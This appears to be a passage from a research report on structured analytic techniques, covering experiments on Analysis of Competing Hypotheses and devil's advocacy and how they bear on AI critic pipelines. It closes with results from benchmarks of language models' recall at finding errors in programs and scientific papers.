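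Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts brought the error down to .09, a total reduction of 61%. Some of that reduction is an artefact, because the average of many random answers approaches 25% for each tribe, which happens to be a decent answer to this problem. When Mandel and colleagues averaged random numbers as a check, the error fell by a comparable amount. The ranking of the tribes is better evidence that averaging helped. It came steadily closer to the Bayesian ranking as they averaged larger groups of analysts, but not when they averaged random numbers. The individual answers evidently contained a little real information and a lot of noise. Most of the reduction in error came from averaging only three analysts, and giving extra weight to the more coherent ones brought no further gain.

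Real forecasts give some support for pooling judgments. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2018 study of a classified prediction market where US analysts traded on geopolitical questions and could see the group's current estimate. Forecasts made in the market were substantially more accurate than those made on the same questions in the usual way.

ACH may even interfere with averaging. In a separate experiment, reported in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), people playing the part of analysts judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Individually, they were about as accurate as a control group. But their averaged judgments were less accurate after ACH than before it, and the gap widened as more people's judgments were averaged. A plausible reason is that a shared procedure leads people to make the same errors, which averaging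 cannot cancel.

### Experiments on confirmation bias

Heuer's main aim was to reduce confirmation bias, and several experiments have looked only at that. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports one of the earliest, in which 24 employees of a research corporation studied the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The experimenters gave them three possible causes: the crew had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. The participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three causes after each round. The early evidence favoured ramming and sabotage, but later evidence counted against both, leaving friction with the least evidence against it. Half the participants filled in an ACH matrix as they read, while the others filled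 it in only at the end.

The researchers measured bias as the correlation between a person's confidence in a cause after one round and how strongly that person rated the next round's evidence in its favour. The correlation was .28 with ACH and .36 without, which is no real difference. Among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, it was .19 with ACH and .77 without. Among former or current analysts, it was .30 with ACH and .18 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

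ACH may help novices, as the journal version by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) is often cited as showing, but that finding compares seven people with five. The analysis treated each person's nine observations as independent, and the researchers had not recruited people with this comparison in mind. ACH also did not shift people from their early favourite, and both groups still gave ramming the most points at the end. Another small benefit of ACH was in how people interpreted neutral evidence. When they read something into it, those without the matrix usually saw support for a hypothesis (61 times out of 78), while ACH users saw support and contradiction about equally often.

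Later experiments were less encouraging. Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH taught to British intelligence staff. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial position effects, in which evidence has more influence if it comes first or last. Enide Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case and let them choose which questions to investigate. Half learned ACH, and half received only general information about cognitive bias. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), a review written for a library of reasoning techniques, reports that ACH had no benefit because both groups already preferred questions that might clear the suspect. Only about a third of the students taught ACH said they had used the matrix.

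In 2024, Dhami and another team published two studies testing whether the matrix itself helps and whether analysts have the bias in the first place. In one, 161 students and staff at a British university chose between two hypotheses using 12 pieces of evidence, each already marked as consistent or inconsistent. Counting only the supporting evidence favored one hypothesis, while counting the contradictions, or both, favored the other. Some people saw Heuer's layout, some saw a matrix turned on its side with the hypotheses in rows, and some read plain text. Only the sideways matrix made people significantly less likely to choose the hypothesis favored by support alone. The researchers suggest that it is easier to read along a row and take in one hypothesis at a time. Heuer wanted analysts to take one piece of evidence at a time instead, and in the British trial his approach seemed to improve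 their judgment of individual facts. Analysts may find the diagnostic items more easily when they read by evidence and add them up more easily when they read by hypothesis.

The other study gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets with no instruction in ACH. The researchers inferred from their choices that 66% had weighed both supporting and contradicting evidence, 19% had counted only support and 15% only contradictions. They then switched which pieces of evidence came from credible sources. Of the people who weighed both kinds, 98% changed their answer accordingly, compared with 73% of those who counted only support and a third of those who counted only contradictions, as ACH recommends. That last group had just nine people, so its result is uncertain. The 66% figure is harder to dismiss, and it fits the British trial, where 16 of the 20 control analysts whose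 method was clear had combined both kinds of evidence. If most analysts already do this, few of them need a technique to correct one-sidedness.

Some professionals show confirmation bias, and methods other than ACH can reduce it. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues worked with most of the national risk analysts in one European country and found that training reduced their bias (*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*). Dhami and colleagues cite earlier work with a video game that scored players on their bias and gave them personal feedback. One session reduced the bias for at least two months. The missing element in ACH may be feedback, since a completed matrix doesn't show analysts whether they were right.

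### Uncertain and overlapping evidence

In the tribe task, analysts were given exact percentages and told to assume that the prisoner had taken a truth serum. Real intelligence is vaguer, so Karvetski and Mandel wrote six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist, and gave them to 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. Each case had a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants, graded for reliability on NATO's scale.

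There was no true answer to compare with, so the researchers used each participant's own reading of the evidence. Before seeing any cases, everyone translated the verbal labels into numbers. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, thinks a top-rated informant is right 95% of the time, and thinks an informant of unknown reliability is right 55% of the time. In one case the background check points to a street artist, the unknown informant agrees, and the top-rated one says gang member. The odds of a street artist are then

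(.75 / .25) × (.55 / .45) × (.05 / .95) ≈ 0.19

or a probability of about 16%. Someone who answers 40% has failed to follow through on their own assumptions.

ACH made no difference to how closely people matched their own Bayesian answers, how far the sum of their two probabilities exceeded 100%, or how often they chose the hypothesis they had just called more likely. It may have made them less reliable. The six cases formed three mirror-image pairs, with the claims about gang members and street artists swapped. ACH users' answers differed by an average of 22 points between the two halves of a pair, compared with 18 points in the control group (p = .05). ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence in their matrices. A claim that a participant considered no better than a coin toss still shifted the ACH scores about a third as much as one the participant considered certain.

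Both groups were also too cautious. After the researchers corrected the totals to 100%, people's answers were on average 13 points away from 50%, while their own assumptions implied 33 points. This caution can coexist with the overconfidence in the tribe task, because people can give too much probability to the whole list of hypotheses and still separate the likely ones too little from the unlikely ones.

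In the experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, two of the clues were perfectly correlated, so the second added no information. ACH users still tended to score both as if they were independent. When the researchers made the redundancy more obvious, people double-counted even more, apparently because seeing the same pattern in two rows encouraged them to copy the ratings from one to the other.

### Confidence and calibration

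Heuer expected ACH to make people less confident, but the experiments offer little support for this. In the British trial, ACH users gave higher probabilities on average than the control group, though chance could explain the difference. In the graffiti cases, ACH users were neither more nor less cautious. The clearest evidence against Heuer's expectation comes from Jana Otzipka (2025), who, according to Product on Purpose, gave 222 law students an ambiguous homicide investigation. Those who used ACH became significantly more confident in their assessments of guilt, although they had shown no confirmation bias for the method to correct. Because the case was ambiguous, their extra confidence can't be scored against the truth, but it seems unjustified. This single experiment with students needs repeating. If the result holds up, ACH would sometimes raise confidence because a review has taken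 place, as Critic C does.

In a 2026 follow-up, *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 people with some knowledge of credibility assessment to act as expert witnesses in a child sexual abuse case. They were looking for adversarial allegiance, the tendency of experts to favour the side that hired them. Participants showed this bias in the evidence they emphasised, and ACH had no significant effect on that or on how credible they found the witness.

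None of these experiments measured calibration in the full sense, which requires many judgments with known outcomes. Whitesmith's experiment and the 2024 layout studies tested for bias or for how people used evidence. Maegherman and colleagues also asked students how likely the suspect was to be guilty, and ACH made no difference to their answers. Lehner and colleagues recorded confidence, but it can't be checked against the truth because nobody knows what caused the explosion on the Iowa. Mandel and colleagues and Karvetski and colleagues came closest by comparing probabilities with a known standard, though the British trial did this for only one problem. Karvetski and Mandel's standard was consistency with people's own assumptions, which can be wrong.

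Analysts might not need to be less confident. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work on real strategic forecasts in which intelligence analysts were *under*confident, and moving their probabilities further from 50% removed much of the error. A technique that made such forecasters less confident would worsen their calibration.

### The case in favour, and what the tasks leave out

In a 2017 review of 12 structured techniques, Stephen Coulthart judged that ACH worked and that the research behind it was very credible. Mandel and colleagues reject this verdict because the studies available at the time were small, often had no proper control group and gave mixed results. In one study of 27 junior engineers, ACH did not consistently beat two other techniques. In another, all nine groups of three students used ACH, so the study could not show whether ACH helped. Groups whose members started with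 different beliefs did show less confirmation bias.

Supporters also point to an experiment by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) says that Folker found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Cheikes and colleagues add that ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another. Jennifer Stromer-Galley and colleagues argued for structured support in 2021, but the technique they studied had no matrix and let supporting evidence count in the ranking, so any success it had would be a reason to drop the most distinctive parts of ACH.

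A better defence is that the experiments tested the wrong thing. In the tribe task, the researchers supplied the hypotheses, the evidence and the exact likelihoods, and the truth serum ruled out deception. In the success stories about ACH, such as the faked fire at Rabta, someone thought of a hypothesis that others had missed. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a less clear one. That is a good reply about weighing evidence, but their task gave participants no chance to come up with hypotheses. The study of junior engineers counted how many hypotheses people generated and found no consistent advantage for ACH, but 27 participants are too few to settle the question. The experiments are therefore evidence against ACH as a way of ranking explanations, but they don't establish whether it helps people think of them.

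### Failures of memory and failures of method

Some of the problems came from the limits of human memory and attention. The matrix did help people keep track of the evidence. In the British trial, 23 of the 25 ACH users took account of all 12 facts, against 17 in the control group. But filling it in is tedious, and people apply the scale unevenly, skip steps and reach conclusions that don't follow from their own scores. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that the many steps also draw attention away from the problem itself, which would harm the best analysts most. Serial position effects probably also come from these limits. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter in Whitesmith's later book on ACH, finds that they likely depend on how much information people receive and how much they must rely on recall. Software that keeps every item available and totals the columns by a fixed rule should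 avoid much of this.

Other failures, such as the neglect of base rates, the double counting and the vagueness of the rating scale, would remain even if the user had a perfect memory. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which the vague scale changes the conclusion. Three analysts agree that five items moderately contradict Hypothesis A and that three items contradict Hypothesis B more strongly. All of them give A a total of −5. For B, the first analyst uses −2 freely and gives −6, the second gives −5, and the third reserves −2 for extreme cases and gives −3. Under the method, the first should prefer A, the second should call it a tie and the third should prefer B, although all three hold the same view of the evidence. Two AI agents with different scoring habits could disagree in the same way.

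The weight people gave to coin-toss evidence doesn't fit neatly under either heading. They had already said the evidence was worthless, but they could still see the claim, and a statement that the suspect was a gang member still looked to them like support for that hypothesis. A language model might well do the same, since it also reads the claim along with the rating.

At least one experiment suggests that replacing the tally with a sounder formula is not enough. In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, a step-by-step method based on Bayes' theorem was as ineffective as ACH at improving accuracy. Instruction in how to set out a problem has worked better. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) taught 43 analysts to draw trees that divide an imagined population into counts of cases. The lesson was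 brief and, unlike ACH, taught analysts to start from the base rates and carry every piece of evidence through to a probability. The share of analysts who consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53% before the lesson to 83% immediately afterwards. Mandel did not test whether the improvement lasted.

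## Assigned and sincere dissent in group experiments

In ACH, analysts use a matrix to test their own conclusions, whereas in devil's advocacy someone else argues against them. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began appointing an official to make the case against each candidate for sainthood. In intelligence work, the advocate presents an assessment that contradicts the prevailing view, "sometimes artificially", to encourage doubt among analysts and decision-makers, according to an abstract by Eyal Pascovich quoted in Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*.

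Psychologists have studied the artificiality of assigned dissent more closely than its other features. Several experiments have compared assigned advocates with authentic dissenters, who hold the opposing view themselves, and the results bear directly on AI critics.

### Israel's devil's advocate office

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with a joint attack. Israeli military intelligence (Aman) had ample warning signs, but its analysts explained them away because they believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had a stronger air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. After an official inquiry, Aman set up a devil's advocate office.

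*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes the devil's advocate office at Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate. Kuperwasser had run Aman's research division for five years. The office regularly criticised the analysts' reports and wrote papers arguing against their conclusions. It also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considered unlikely. Aman staffed the office with experienced officers whom the analysts respected, and its memos went straight to the head of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers. Any analyst who sincerely disagreed with their own department could also write a "different opinion" memo, but analysts seldom did. Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessments may already have included their opinions.

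*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reports that the office had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists by September 2023. Most of Israel's leaders believed that Hamas wanted calm in Gaza. The head of the office argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, and warned of this in writing on September 21 and 26, in a speech on September 26 and in a presentation to the head of military intelligence on September 27. Nobody acted on the warnings, and Hamas attacked on October 7.

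The advocate was right, but it made no difference. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger office would have persuaded anyone. Authentic dissenters fared no better. Border sentries and junior analysts had reported that Hamas was rehearsing an attack, and one commander threatened a sentry with a court-martial for talking "nonsense".

An office that routinely writes contrary papers will sometimes be right, so the September warnings alone don't show that the method works, even as analysis. The office's accuracy depends on how many of its other warnings came to nothing. The routine also weakens each warning, as it does with AlphaLab's critic, so a commander has to judge each opposing paper entirely on its arguments.

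### American and Dutch experience

The 1973 war also embarrassed American intelligence, which had failed to predict it. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how William Colby, then head of the CIA, tried to build an automatic challenge into the analysis. His staff tried a devil's advocate three times and interviewed senior managers, most of whom opposed making the role permanent. Some said an advocate drifts towards extreme positions because everyone knows it is an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the analysts had no grounds to accept. George Carver, who oversaw the national estimates, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are.

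Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, thought instead that a challenge was valuable mainly because the challenger had a different perspective, so the job should go to someone without the analysts' preconceptions, or "at least not the same ones". In February 1975, Colby's staff proposed a compromise: using an advocate only for papers where a mistake would be especially serious. Marchio found no record of a decision. The CIA set up a permanent unit for this kind of challenge, the Red Cell, only after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

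The Dutch military intelligence service has had an advocate's office since 2008. Claver, who now heads the office, says in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence* that it began with dozens of reviews a year and discussed each one with the analysts concerned. He warns of "contrarian fatigue" among colleagues who hear too much criticism, and says some departments came to see the reviews as management oversight. In *Devil's Advocacy within Dutch military intelligence (2008-2020)*, Claver and van de Meeberg (2021) write that the office also tells management how much customers value the service's output.

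Claver believes the office works, and one benefit he lists is that it "strengthens decision-makers' confidence in intelligence outputs". He gives no figures on whether the reviewed assessments proved more accurate, so we can't tell whether the extra confidence is deserved, as after a clean review from Critic B, or undeserved, as with Critic C.

Management assigns the Dutch office's reviewers to investigate an assessment and report what they find, without fixing the conclusion in advance. A pure devil's advocate, by contrast, has to argue that the assessment is wrong, whatever the evidence shows.

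### Assigned criticism compared with none

Management researchers began testing devil's advocacy decades ago, usually comparing it with two alternatives. In the expert approach, decision-makers receive a recommended plan unchallenged. In dialectical inquiry, a critic attacks the plan and defends a counterplan. Charles Schwenk reviewed these experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, which *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites as evidence that such techniques improve group decisions. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk) also concludes that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both work better than the expert approach.

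Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, later found the same in teams whose members held different information. Each member had a clue the others lacked, so a team could identify the best option only by pooling what its members knew. Teams usually do this badly because they spend their time on facts everyone already has. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal friction, which the researchers thought might make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the clues are harder to piece together.

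Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raise a possible confound in all of this evidence. A group with a devil's advocate hears more criticism, but it also follows a more structured procedure, which might account for the improvement. The same kind of confound could affect tests of AI critics, because adding a critic also adds another pass over the work. A fair test would give the comparison pipeline a second pass of equal length with no instruction to criticize the work.

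### The same arguments from an advocate and a dissenter

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether assigning someone the role of dissenter matters when the arguments stay the same. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes her first experiment. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands ranging from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Every participant initially favoured less than $150,000.

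The messages from the rest of the group were preprogrammed. Two of the supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. Participants believed either that this dissent was sincere or that the experimenter had asked for it, but the arguments were identical in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the apparently sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases, and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position, although the technique is meant to make people question it. Nemeth calls this effect *bolstering*.

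Nemeth reports the bolstering as a difference between the advocate and the sincere dissenter, which doesn't establish that an advocate leaves people more entrenched than no opposition at all. A list of supporting thoughts also doesn't measure confidence. And because nobody can say what the right compensation was, the experiment could not test whether balanced thinking led to better answers.

In a second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether a devil's advocate could be made as effective as an authentic dissenter. They compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing the dissenter's comments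 from the same script every time. Afterwards, participants proposed as many solutions as they could.

People who had faced the authentic dissenter proposed more solutions and better ones. Results did not differ among the three advocates on any measure. This is surprising for the advocate who believed the assigned position, because this person held the same view as the authentic dissenter and made the same arguments, and the audience knew the advocate believed them. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked this advocate to argue the position.

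### Why an assigned objection might count for less

Some discounting of an assigned objection is reasonable. Suppose a group's view is right 90% of the time, and that a sincere dissenter comes forward in 60% of the cases where it is wrong but only 10% of those where it is right. When one does come forward, the probability that the group is wrong rises from 10% to

(.10 × .60) / (.10 × .60 + .90 × .10) = .40

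An assigned advocate always comes forward, so the advocate's presence leaves the probability at 10%. Only the quality of the arguments can change it.

Ordinary discounting can't fully explain Nemeth's results. In the second experiment, participants knew that one of the advocates really disagreed with them, so they had the same information they would have had from a dissenter, yet the benefit still disappeared. Ordinary discounting also wouldn't lead people to produce more arguments for their own side.

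Nemeth gives two social explanations. She told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". Listeners can't hope to change the mind of someone playing a part, so they take the arguments less seriously. A sincere dissenter also shows courage by accepting the group's displeasure, which makes listeners wonder whether they are mistaken. Both explanations are plausible, but they are Nemeth's reflections on the results, and the experiments did not test them separately.

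*Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, argues instead that advocates often make a feeble challenge because they have little to gain from a vigorous one. This may well happen in real meetings, but it can't explain Nemeth's results, because her advocates and dissenters used the same script.

Nemeth's use of a script helps to reconcile her findings with the more favourable ones. In an ordinary devil's advocacy experiment, the advocate raises objections that the group would otherwise not have heard, and these can improve the decision even if listeners discount them. Nemeth kept the objections the same and measured what was lost when the critic was assigned the role. Assigned criticism can therefore be better than none but less effective than the same criticism from someone who means it. Nemeth also measured ideas and thoughts, while Schwenk's review and Waddell and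 colleagues examined the quality of decisions.

### Groups that really disagree

The dissenters in Nemeth's experiments were fictional, so we can learn little from her experiments about how a group behaves when its members truly disagree. German researchers created groups with real disagreement by first asking people for their opinions, then sorting people into groups based on those opinions.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested whether three-person groups preferred information that supported the option they favoured. The participants were 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Half of the conditions also included a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than the devil's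 advocate did.

They also identified confidence as an important mediator, meaning that dissent affected the search through its effect on confidence. This suggests that disagreement made people less sure of themselves and that less confident people looked at more opposing evidence. If so, even a uniform drop in confidence can be useful, because it can prompt a search for the missing evidence. An AI pipeline would get this benefit only if it responded to lower confidence by doing more work, rather than subtracting 30 points and moving on to the next conclusion.

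Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used a similar design to study why groups put more money into failing projects. Groups divided funds between two alternatives over several rounds. Those with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist with a losing choice. Perhaps the role made the member who already had doubts feel freer to press them. Greitemeyer et al. also rightly question whether the groups' behaviour was rational, since a project that has lost money may still be the better investment.

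The clearest evidence on accuracy comes from the 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, because its task had a correct answer. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good qualities and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student saw only part of this information, and in every student's part the best candidate had three good and three bad qualities, while the others had four good and two bad. In pretests, 87% of people who had all the information chose the best candidate, compared with 11% of those who had one student's share.

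The researchers formed groups according to the members' initial choices:

| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All members had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

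Disagreement seems to have helped even when every opinion in the group was wrong. In the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 26% of such groups found the answer, compared with 7% of groups that agreed. The evidence for this gain is fairly thin (p = .044), with a rough 95% confidence interval of 3 to 35 percentage points. Groups that disagreed also talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15 and brought up 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. An earlier experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus found no benefit, as 12% of groups that disagreed found the answer, compared with 24% of groups that agreed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues consider their own test sounder because they sorted people by their actual opinions.

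Having someone who was right made a larger difference, raising the success rate from 26% to 62%. Assignment to these groups was partly non-random because so few students initially favoured the best candidate. Even so, a dissenter's accuracy evidently matters, as does the discussion dissent provokes. This experiment had no devil's advocate, so it didn't measure how much of either benefit an assigned critic would provide.

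### What happened to confidence

Most of these experiments are about thinking, searching and deciding. Confidence appears among the main results of only one.

| Experiment | Main outcome | Main result | Confidence among the main results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth's injury case, in Spirituality & Health | Thoughts about the case | More one-sided after an advocate than after a sincere dissenter | No |
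| Nemeth and colleagues | Number and quality of solutions | Best after a sincere dissenter | No |
| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey | Balance of information sought | Real disagreement reduced bias more than an advocate | Yes, as a mediator |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues | Persistence with a losing choice | Lower with real disagreement and an advocate together | No |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Choice of the best candidate | Real disagreement raised the success rate | No |
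| Waddell and colleagues | Decision quality | Better with an advocate than in free discussion | No |

None of these results measures calibration. The pilot experiment came closest to making that possible, since it had a known answer and 135 groups. If the groups had also stated their confidence, the researchers could have checked whether disagreement brought it closer to the success rate and whether the groups that were right were more confident than those that were wrong.

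Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Janet Sniezek in which groups whose members had disagreed beforehand were less overconfident. That is encouraging for real disagreement, but the reduction could come from a uniform drop in confidence. For assigned advocates, the nearest evidence is Nemeth's bolstering finding, which suggests that confidence might rise but doesn't establish that it does. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also caution that a more open discussion is not necessarily more accurate.

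### Prompted critics as assigned dissenters

A model prompted to criticise a conclusion is an assigned dissenter, since it would defend the same conclusion if prompted to. Product on Purpose's *Authentic Dissent*, a set of instructions for AI agents, applies this lesson from Nemeth's work. It treats a model's contrarian output as constructed, and is meant to help human teams make room for real dissent, not to supply it.

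Neither of the "authentic" dissenters in Nemeth's experiments held the view being argued. One was a computer program and the other was an accomplice following a script. They worked because participants believed the dissent was spontaneous. The experiments therefore show that listeners respond differently when they think an objection was assigned, not that the objection must be sincere. The effect of an AI critic should then depend on who reads the critique and what that reader knows about its origin.

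Some of the suggested causes of bolstering require a human audience that knows the dissent is assigned. People may stop engaging because they can't persuade someone who is playing a role, or they may be less impressed because the role takes less courage than sincere dissent. Friction and contrarian fatigue also require a human audience. A proposer model has no standing in the group to protect and doesn't get tired of colleagues, although it might imitate these reactions because it learned from human writing. A person who reads the pipeline's log could have any of them, and this report covers experiments on human reviewers later.

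Rebuttal is the most likely of the other causes that could operate in a model that reads the critique. Many pipelines require the proposer to answer each objection, and a language model generates each new word from the text before it, so its written defence of its conclusion becomes part of the input to its next confidence estimate. This would be bolstering without an audience, and it may contribute to the rise in confidence that researchers have seen in some debates between models. A designer could guard against it by taking the final estimate from a fresh agent that is given the conclusion and the critique but not the rebuttal.

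Weak objections could have a similar effect. A proposer that easily answers five poor criticisms may treat this as evidence that the conclusion is sound. Whether that is justified depends on the critic's record, as with the clean reviews from Critics B and C, and neither the proposer nor a human reader usually has that record.

A model may also give a critique less weight if the prompt attributes it to a "devil's advocate", either because such objections really are less informative or because people in its training data dismiss them. Nemeth's design could be used almost unchanged to test this. Researchers could give a proposer the same critique, describing it either as an assigned attack or as the conclusion of an agent that had worked on the problem independently, and compare how much the proposer's confidence changes on true and false conclusions.

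The benefits of dissent may transfer to AI pipelines less easily than the problems. In the pilot experiment, each member had different facts, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. A critic that runs on the proposer's model and reads the same files is more like a group member with the same information sheet as everyone else. It may notice an error in the reasoning, but it has no new facts to contribute. FALCA's Falsifier is better placed to supply them because it searches for evidence itself. In 1974, Shryock advised choosing a challenger with different preconceptions, which today would favour a critic built on a different model.

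The closest AI equivalent of the German groups would be several agents that work separately, with different data or base models, and compare conclusions only at the end. Their disagreement would be informative in a way that a prompted objection is not, because nobody told them to disagree. A pipeline could then use a critic to examine the points where they differed, which is roughly the combination that worked for Greitemeyer and colleagues.

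## How well language models find flaws, and what passing their review is worth

How far a passed review should raise someone's belief in a conclusion depends on how often the critic passes true conclusions and how often it passes false ones. Bayes' theorem combines the two rates most simply in odds, the probability that the conclusion is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | true) / P(pass | false)

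Suppose a pipeline produces 100 conclusions, 30 of them true, and a critic passes 90% of the true ones, or 27. If the critic catches only 20% of the 70 false ones, the other 56 also pass, and a conclusion that passes has about a 33% chance of being true. If it catches 80% of the false ones, only 14 pass, and the chance rises to about 66%.

Any rise in confidence beyond what the formula allows is unjustified. A reader who goes from 30% to 66% after the weaker critic's approval is overconfident by 33 points. A list of the critic's good catches won't reveal this mistake. For example, AlphaLab's critic found a subtle closing-price bug, but nobody knows how many bugs it missed.

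Most benchmarks measure only *recall*, the share of known errors that a reviewer finds. For a conclusion with a single flaw, P(pass | false) is one minus the recall. P(pass | true) is harder to measure because someone first has to establish that the research is sound.

### The low scores of 2025

REFUTE, a benchmark from February 2025, tests whether a model can find an input that makes an incorrect program fail. For example, a program for packing a knapsack might always take the item with the highest value per kilogram first. With a 9 kg limit, one $8 item weighing 7 kg and three $3 items weighing 3 kg each, it takes the $8 item and has no room for anything else, although the three smaller items would fit and are worth $9 together. Software can check such a counterexample by running both the faulty program and a correct one on it, so the benchmark needs no human judge.

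Models found counterexamples for under 9% of the wrong programs. Even if a critic with that detection rate never rejected a correct program, its approval would raise the probability that a program is correct from 30% to only 32%. The test is strict, though, because a reviewer can sometimes see that a method is wrong without being able to construct an input that breaks it.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested models on whole papers. Their benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 papers with 91 real errors, taken from withdrawn manuscripts and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published work. They kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged; 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. Ten models received the text and images of each paper and had to list every error and its location.

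The best of them, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Its precision, the share of its flags that matched a known error, was 6.1%. These figures imply nearly four flags per paper. SPOT counts any flag that isn't on its list as false, even if the model has found a real error that the list missed. Son and colleagues examined some of the output with experts and judged such finds very unlikely.

The models also rarely found the same error more than once when they reviewed a paper eight times. Given four attempts, o3 found 38% of the errors at least once. It found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures, while GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44% of them. A model's overall recall can therefore differ greatly from its recall on most kinds of error.

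### How far newer models have moved

The figures from 2025 are now badly out of date for errors that a reader can find in the text. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested error detection in economics papers that evaluate policies. The first reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, caught around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models caught five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% in papers with one error each. The lowest price for 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year. Recall still drops when a paper has several errors, and the models' confidence scores are too poorly calibrated to be used to decide which papers a human can skip.

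Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, used 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT, all in mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them in a single reading. Google's tool, which runs on the same model but divides the paper into segments and spends more computation on the harder ones, found 90%.

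They print SPOT's original 21.1% in the same table but acknowledge that it covers every type of error, including the duplicated images, and comes from a stricter grader. The most comparable earlier figure is o3's 63% in four attempts. The improvement from 63% to 90% is still large, though smaller than the one from 21.1%.

In one paper on dual Banach spaces, Gemini on its own accepted a false claim, while the full tool constructed a counterexample that broke the main theorem. REFUTE tested models on a similar task in 2025, and researchers have since built systems specifically for it. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an agent that searches for inputs that break a given competition program, and the training method in *Learning to Disprove* (2026) produced models that substantially outperformed existing ones at writing formal counterexamples. REFUTE's 9% is probably a poor guide to what a good critic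 can do now.

AI reviewers still vary widely in the share of errors they find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers and ran twelve reviewing systems on them. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The best system for astrophysics found 71% of the errors in that field, and the best for machine learning found 81%.

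Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. If each model approved 90% of sound work, approval from GPT-5.5 would raise a 30% belief that a work is sound to about 49%, while approval from Gemini would leave it at 30%. Two small open models trained on real peer reviews found less than 3% of the errors, even in papers from machine learning, the field they were trained on.

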